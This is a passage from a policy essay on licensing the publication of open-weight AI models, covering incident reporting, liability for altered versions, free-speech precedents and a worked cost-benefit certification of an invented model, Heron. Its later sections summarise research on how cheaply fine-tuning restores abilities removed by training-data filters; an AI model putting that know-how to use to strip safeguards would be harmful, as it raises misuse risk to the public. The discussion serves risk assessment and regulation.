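Incident reports are a way to check the forecast in the safety case. The developer should report what it learns, but hosts, hospitals and security firms will often learn more. Suppose the forecast was one added hospital incident in 50 years, and investigators show that the model made two attacks possible in its first year. If the forecast was right, the chance of that was about one in 5,000. Two incidents can therefore discredit the forecast, although even many years without an incident could not confirm it. The authority can then warn hospitals and correct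 the forecasting method for later applicants.

The certifier can also refuse to certify the developer's next model, which may be its strongest remaining power over a company that wants to keep publishing. It should use this power against developers that concealed results or broke a condition. If it refused the next certificate after every reported incident, developers would stop looking for incidents.

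### Who answers for altered versions

It would be unworkable to require a new certificate for every altered version that third parties publish, but if no altered version needed one, a well-funded company could retrain a certified model into something far more dangerous.

The worst-case test suggests which altered models should need their own certificate. If assessors assumed an attacker with $1 million to spend, the original certificate already accounts for any alteration that costs less, and the original developer is responsible for that estimate. Anyone who spends more than that retraining the model, like the biotechnology start-up in METR's example, should need a certificate before publishing the result. People who remove safeguards to help criminals would remain liable, whatever they spent.

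The July FRONTIER Act is unclear about who counts as a "frontier developer". Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the computing used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning. On one reading, a student who fine-tuned a very large open model for an afternoon would qualify and have to publish a report on the model's risks. The drafters probably did not intend that, and adding a sentence to the Act could rule it out.

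### Foreign developers will publish anyway

A certificate required only in the United States cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from releasing an open-weight model. The FRONTIER Act would cover companies operating in foreign commerce, but an American fine does little to deter a company with no American assets. This objection to certification is particularly strong while the best Chinese open model outperforms the best American one, because refusing to certify the American model then probably prevents little harm.

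But foreign developers want customers. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as publishing them, and businesses and public bodies could require a certificate before using a model. Duties on American hosts would apply wherever a model came from. Because anyone can download the weights, the authority could also test foreign models without the developer's cooperation and tell likely targets what to expect.

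These measures would affect ordinary businesses much more than criminals, who can use an uncertified copy. The case for blocking a domestic release is therefore strongest when the model is well ahead of anything foreign developers have published. Blocking it then gives defenders months to prepare before a foreign developer catches up. When the domestic model is behind foreign ones, the authority would do better to focus on warning defenders.

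### Small and academic developers cannot pay

A university laboratory could not afford an uplift trial with 600 participants, but it would rarely need one. An authority could start with a cheap automated test of an altered copy of the model, and certify weak models on that result and a short declaration. Most academic models would need nothing more, and lightly modified versions of certified models would not need a certificate.

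Fees on larger applicants could pay for the harder cases. CAISI's proposed budget would be $300 million over three years, which is 3% of the minimum that a single "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act would have spent on AI in that time. Companies that pay these fees should have no say in which assessor gets which job. Otherwise, small developers would have reason to suspect that their competitors were judging them.

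### A licence to publish and free speech

In the United States, a law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon under export rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. It held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants no meaningful access to the courts. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline once they had referred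 a case to the president. The decision is not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government has more freedom to regulate those functions. A rule regulating them must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restrict speech no more than necessary.

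Weights seem more functional than the programs in either case. No one writes them one by one, nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers, and people use them almost entirely by running them. The Ninth Circuit stressed that its ruling did not cover all software, and it left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights resemble object code more than source code.

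There is a serious argument that sharing weights is expression. Researchers exchange weights to show one another what they have found, much as Bernstein wanted to do with his program, and a developer's choices about how a model answers may be expression too. The purpose of the rule also matters. A court might examine a limit on what a model can explain about viruses much more strictly than a limit on its ability to break into networks, because the first comes closer to regulating information while the second concerns what the model does.

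The distinction could also settle who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and prove its case there. The Court later held that content-neutral permit schemes need not meet all these requirements. If judges regard a weights licence as regulating function, the law can probably put the burden on the applicant. If they think it regulates content, the government may have to go to court each time, as Anthropic's draft already requires. The Senate draft that Stan describes would instead leave the company to challenge a decision in federal court, which might not meet that standard.

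A voluntary certificate largely avoids the problem because a developer can publish without one. A power to block the most dangerous releases still raises it, so legislators should keep that power narrow, with a short deadline and prompt access to a court.

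## A worked certification decision

Suppose a developer applies for a certificate to publish the weights of Heron, an invented model. Heron is somewhat better at hacking and biology than the best open model already public. The developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, tested an altered copy, ran a monitored preview for eight weeks and set up a channel for reporting abuse. It did not filter the training data. The figures for Heron are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, though published estimates exist for some of the quantities.

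### The application

| Illustrative figure | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Major cyber incidents a year without the release | 20 | 20 |
| Rise caused by the release | 2% | 10% |
| Loss per incident | $50 million | $50 million |
| **Added cyber loss per year** | **$20 million** | **$100 million** |
| Yearly chance of a biological catastrophe without the release | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Multiplier on that chance with the release | 1.0 | 1.5 |
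| Loss from a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| **Added biological loss per year** | **$0** | **$500 million** |
| **Total added loss per year** | **$20 million** | **$600 million** |

Without the release, a 0.1% annual chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the release multiplies that expected loss by 1.5, it rises to $1.5 billion a year, and only the extra $500 million is due to the release.

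The developer estimates that people would gain $300 million a year from having Heron's weights now rather than waiting for them and using the hosted service. About $220 million would go to software companies and their customers. The other $80 million would go to hospitals and laboratories that cannot send their records to an outside company.

The harm is twice the benefit on the high estimate and one-fifteenth of the benefit on the low estimate. At the midpoint of the range, $310 million, the two are almost equal, but the midpoint is the right average only if every value in the range is equally likely. An assessor who thought the multiplier had a 20% chance of being 1.5 and was otherwise 1.0 would expect a biological loss of only $100 million. The decision therefore depends on how likely the assessor thinks the upper end of the range is.

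### Why the biological estimate decides

The highest estimate of the cyber loss, $100 million, is a third of the benefit. Heron breaks even at a biological multiplier of 1.2 with that loss and 1.28 with a loss of $20 million, so the fivefold uncertainty about the cyber loss hardly changes the break-even point.

The cyber figures are plausible, but they could easily be too low. *UK faces four major cyberattacks weekly* (Cueto, 2025) reports that Britain alone recorded 18 "highly significant" incidents in a year, close to Heron's 20. It also recorded 204 nationally significant incidents, more than double the year before, so a baseline can be out of date by the time an authority uses it. The law firm Slaughter and May cites an estimate of more than £300 million for the attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer, several times Heron's $50 million. One very expensive attack does not establish an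 average, but an average of only $150 million would make the cyber loss alone cancel the benefit.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger rise than Heron's 2% to 10%. It estimates that a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $136 billion a year to global cybercrime losses if its weights were open, which is 27% of the paper's $500 billion baseline. That figure is far too high for one release that improves slightly on models already public, because the baseline has no AI in it and the estimate leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. The paper also assumes that open weights do twice the harm of public access through a hosted service, and acknowledges that it has no source for this.

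The starting figure for biology closely matches one in Righetti's study. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the study put the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.1%. They expected it to rise to 0.6%, a multiplier of 6, if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Heron's multiplier of 1.5 is defensible only if existing open models already give most of that help, which tests of altered copies could show.

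The table keeps the cyber loss at $100 million and changes only the multiplier.

| Illustrative multiplier | Added biological loss | Total added loss | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $0 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 1.1 | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| 1.2 | $200 million | $300 million | $0 |
| 1.5 | $500 million | $600 million | −$300 million |
| 6.0 | $5 billion | $5.1 billion | −$4.8 billion |

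### Adding a data filter

Heron also has a problem with the misuse criterion, because its developer left out an affordable precaution. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. If Heron cost $200 million to train, a similar filter might have cost about $2 million. Even retraining the whole model for $200 million would cost less than the high estimate of what the filter could save in a year.

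Suppose the developer retrains Heron on filtered data and claims that the highest plausible multiplier is now 1.1. The biological loss falls to $100 million and the total to $200 million, so the benefit exceeds the harm by $100 million. The certification decision now depends on whether the assessor believes the developer's estimate of the multiplier.

The published experiments on filtering do not establish it. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models, which could still use dangerous information that someone supplied. Undoing a filter may also be very cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and the computing cost about $80 for the largest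 model.

By one estimate, reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. This is probably too low for a full reversal, since the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after an attack of the length the estimate assumes. But even ten times as much would be only $1,000, so the developer should show how hard the data is to collect.

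Newer methods take more text to undo, but an attacker can still undo them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. In a model of 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical knowledge took about 13 times as much text as after a leading unlearning method. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also trained the model to be bad at the forbidden subject. In a model of one billion weights, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Both studies used ordinary medical text as a stand-in for dangerous biology. If the twentyfold increase carried over to a filter that costs $100 to undo, undoing it would cost $2,000.

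An uplift trial would be more convincing, because it measures what people can do with the model. Yet a multiplier as small as 1.1 is very hard to confirm. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the main tasks. At that rate, a trial would need about 860 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a multiplier of 1.5, and about 18,000 for a multiplier of 1.1. A trial of an easier task would need far fewer people. In the same study, 55% of the group without AI succeeded in growing cells, and at that rate about 1,000 people per group would be enough to detect a multiplier of 1.1.

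A trial of one task still doesn't measure the rest of the attack. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and find that existing tests mostly cover the early, informational ones. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so small gains compound. If Heron helped at two stages, a total multiplier of 1.5 would correspond to a gain of about 22% at each, and a multiplier of 1.1 to only about 5%. The developer would have to estimate the gain at every stage and explain how the filter lowers it.

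The file for the 1.1 should therefore contain a trial in which people use the altered copy, as well as stage-by-stage estimates from experts who have seen all the results. It should also contain the paired models and outside attacks that any claim about a filter needs.

No open developer has published all of this, though Reflection AI has run a small trial of written plans and is just beginning laboratory trials.

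### If the filter is weaker than claimed

If someone defeats the filter and publishes the result, Heron's multiplier returns to 1.5 and the total loss to $600 million a year. On the high estimates,

**expected loss per year = $200 million + ($400 million × chance that the filter fails)**

This equals the $300 million benefit when the filter has a 25% chance of failing. The assessor must therefore be more than 75% confident that the filter will hold, and must also accept the 1.1 for a filter that holds.

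The result also depends on when the filter fails. If it lasts nine months, the first year breaks even. If it lasts three months, the loss is $500 million in the first year and $600 million in each later year, until better open models make Heron irrelevant. Because safeguards may not last, Tse and colleagues recommend attaching wider uncertainty to estimates of remaining risk for open models than for hosted ones.

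### Four decisions on the same file

The four decisions below concern the filtered version of Heron. In this example, the assessor estimates a 10% chance that the filter will fail, and better open models will replace Heron in two years.

**A strict limit on added risk.** Suppose the law allows a release to add at most two major cyber incidents a year and at most a one-in-20,000 yearly chance of a biological catastrophe. The assessor might write:

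> The certificate is refused. Heron could add two major cyber incidents a year, which is within the limit. Even if the filter works as claimed, Heron could add a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a biological catastrophe, which is twice the limit. The law does not allow benefits to offset this risk. The developer may apply again with evidence for a multiplier of 1.05 or less.

This rule is easy to apply and hard to lobby against, but it is less exact than it looks. A filter that works as claimed would have passed under a limit of one in 10,000, and no experiment can distinguish a multiplier of 1.05 from one of 1.1.

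**A balance of harms and benefits.** With a 10% chance that the filter fails, the expected loss is $240 million a year.

The authority granted Heron a certificate. On the high estimates, Heron would cause expected losses of $240 million a year and bring benefits of $300 million. The authority would have refused the version without the data filter. It would also have refused this version if it had put the chance of failure above 25%.

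The margin is $60 million a year, and it depends on a judgment about the filter that another assessor could reasonably dispute. An assessor who put the chance of failure at 30% would refuse the application.

**Release after six months' delay.** Delay alone would give up $150 million of benefit to avoid $120 million of expected harm. But if six months of attacks by outside testers would show for certain whether the filter holds, then waiting and publishing only if it does would be worth $135 million over the two years, compared with $120 million for publishing now.

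> The authority has postponed its decision until 5 June 2027 to find out whether an attacker with $1 million can defeat the filter. An assessor whom the developer did not choose will run the attacks. If the filter withstands them, the authority will grant the certificate on that date; otherwise, it will refuse it. The developer may offer Heron as a hosted service in the meantime.

On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above about 8%. Waiting also places a heavy burden on people who need their own copy. Open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the delay would more than double their usual wait.

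In a **release with conditions**, the authority ties publication to results instead of a date. Suppose outside testers can run a shorter set of attacks in two months, while hospitals and other likely targets use Heron to find and fix their own weaknesses. Suppose also that this early access cuts the added cyber loss by 30%, to $70 million.

> The certificate is granted and will take effect once three conditions are met. Outside testers must have tried and failed to defeat the filter by combining fine-tuning with supplied documents. Security teams must have had access for two months. The developer must have published the full test results. If the testers defeat the filter, the certificate lapses and the developer may not publish these weights.

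If the shorter tests catch three in four failures, this decision is worth about $200 million over the two years. The six-month delay would be worth about $175 million with the same early access. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in a similar order, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the public got hosted access, and Z.ai released the weights after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai made that decision itself, but Heron's developer would need an outsider's agreement.

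Release with conditions is the best of the four options if the dollar figures are right. It provides the most useful information before publication and makes users wait two months instead of six. It would be a poor choice if the developer could negotiate weaker conditions, or if the authority felt unable to refuse after the testers had succeeded.

### What the dollar figures hide

The largest assumption in the example is the $1 trillion. Righetti equates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, $1 trillion corresponds to about 120,000 deaths with no other damage counted. His central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 2.5 million deaths, which would come to about $21 trillion.

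With that figure, the filtered Heron's added biological loss is $2.1 billion a year on the high estimate, seven times the benefit. The break-even multiplier falls from 1.2 to about 1.01. The balance would then require refusal, and neither a delay nor the conditions would change that, because even a filter that worked as claimed would not be good enough. Only the strict limit gives the same result as before, since it depends on the probability of a catastrophe and not on its monetary cost. This is one more reason to keep a separate limit for biological harm.

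An average also makes a rare disaster look like a small, regular loss. At 120,000 deaths per catastrophe, the filtered Heron would add up to 12 expected deaths a year. In almost every year it would cause none, but in a year with a catastrophe the deaths would come all at once, hospitals would be overwhelmed, and no developer or insurer could pay the damages.

Most of the people at risk would get nothing from the release. Software companies and their customers would receive $220 million of the yearly benefit, while an epidemic could kill people in countries where hardly anyone uses Heron.

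The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues point out that analysts can check and correct cybercrime estimates against records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, no modern one is known to have succeeded, and the casualties are hypothetical. They therefore declined to set a numerical threshold for biology. The reviewers of Righetti's study gave a 90% range of 0.01% to 1% for the yearly chance that Heron's developer puts at 0.1%. With the multiplier at 1.1 and the loss at $1 trillion, that range alone puts the added biological loss between $10 million and $1 billion a year.

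*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and a single total of $200 million for Heron would be an example. The assessor should report cyber losses, the chance of a catastrophe and expected deaths on separate lines, each with its range and the source of its weakest figure. Officials who want to certify Heron would then have to say which biological estimate they rely on and why they believe it.
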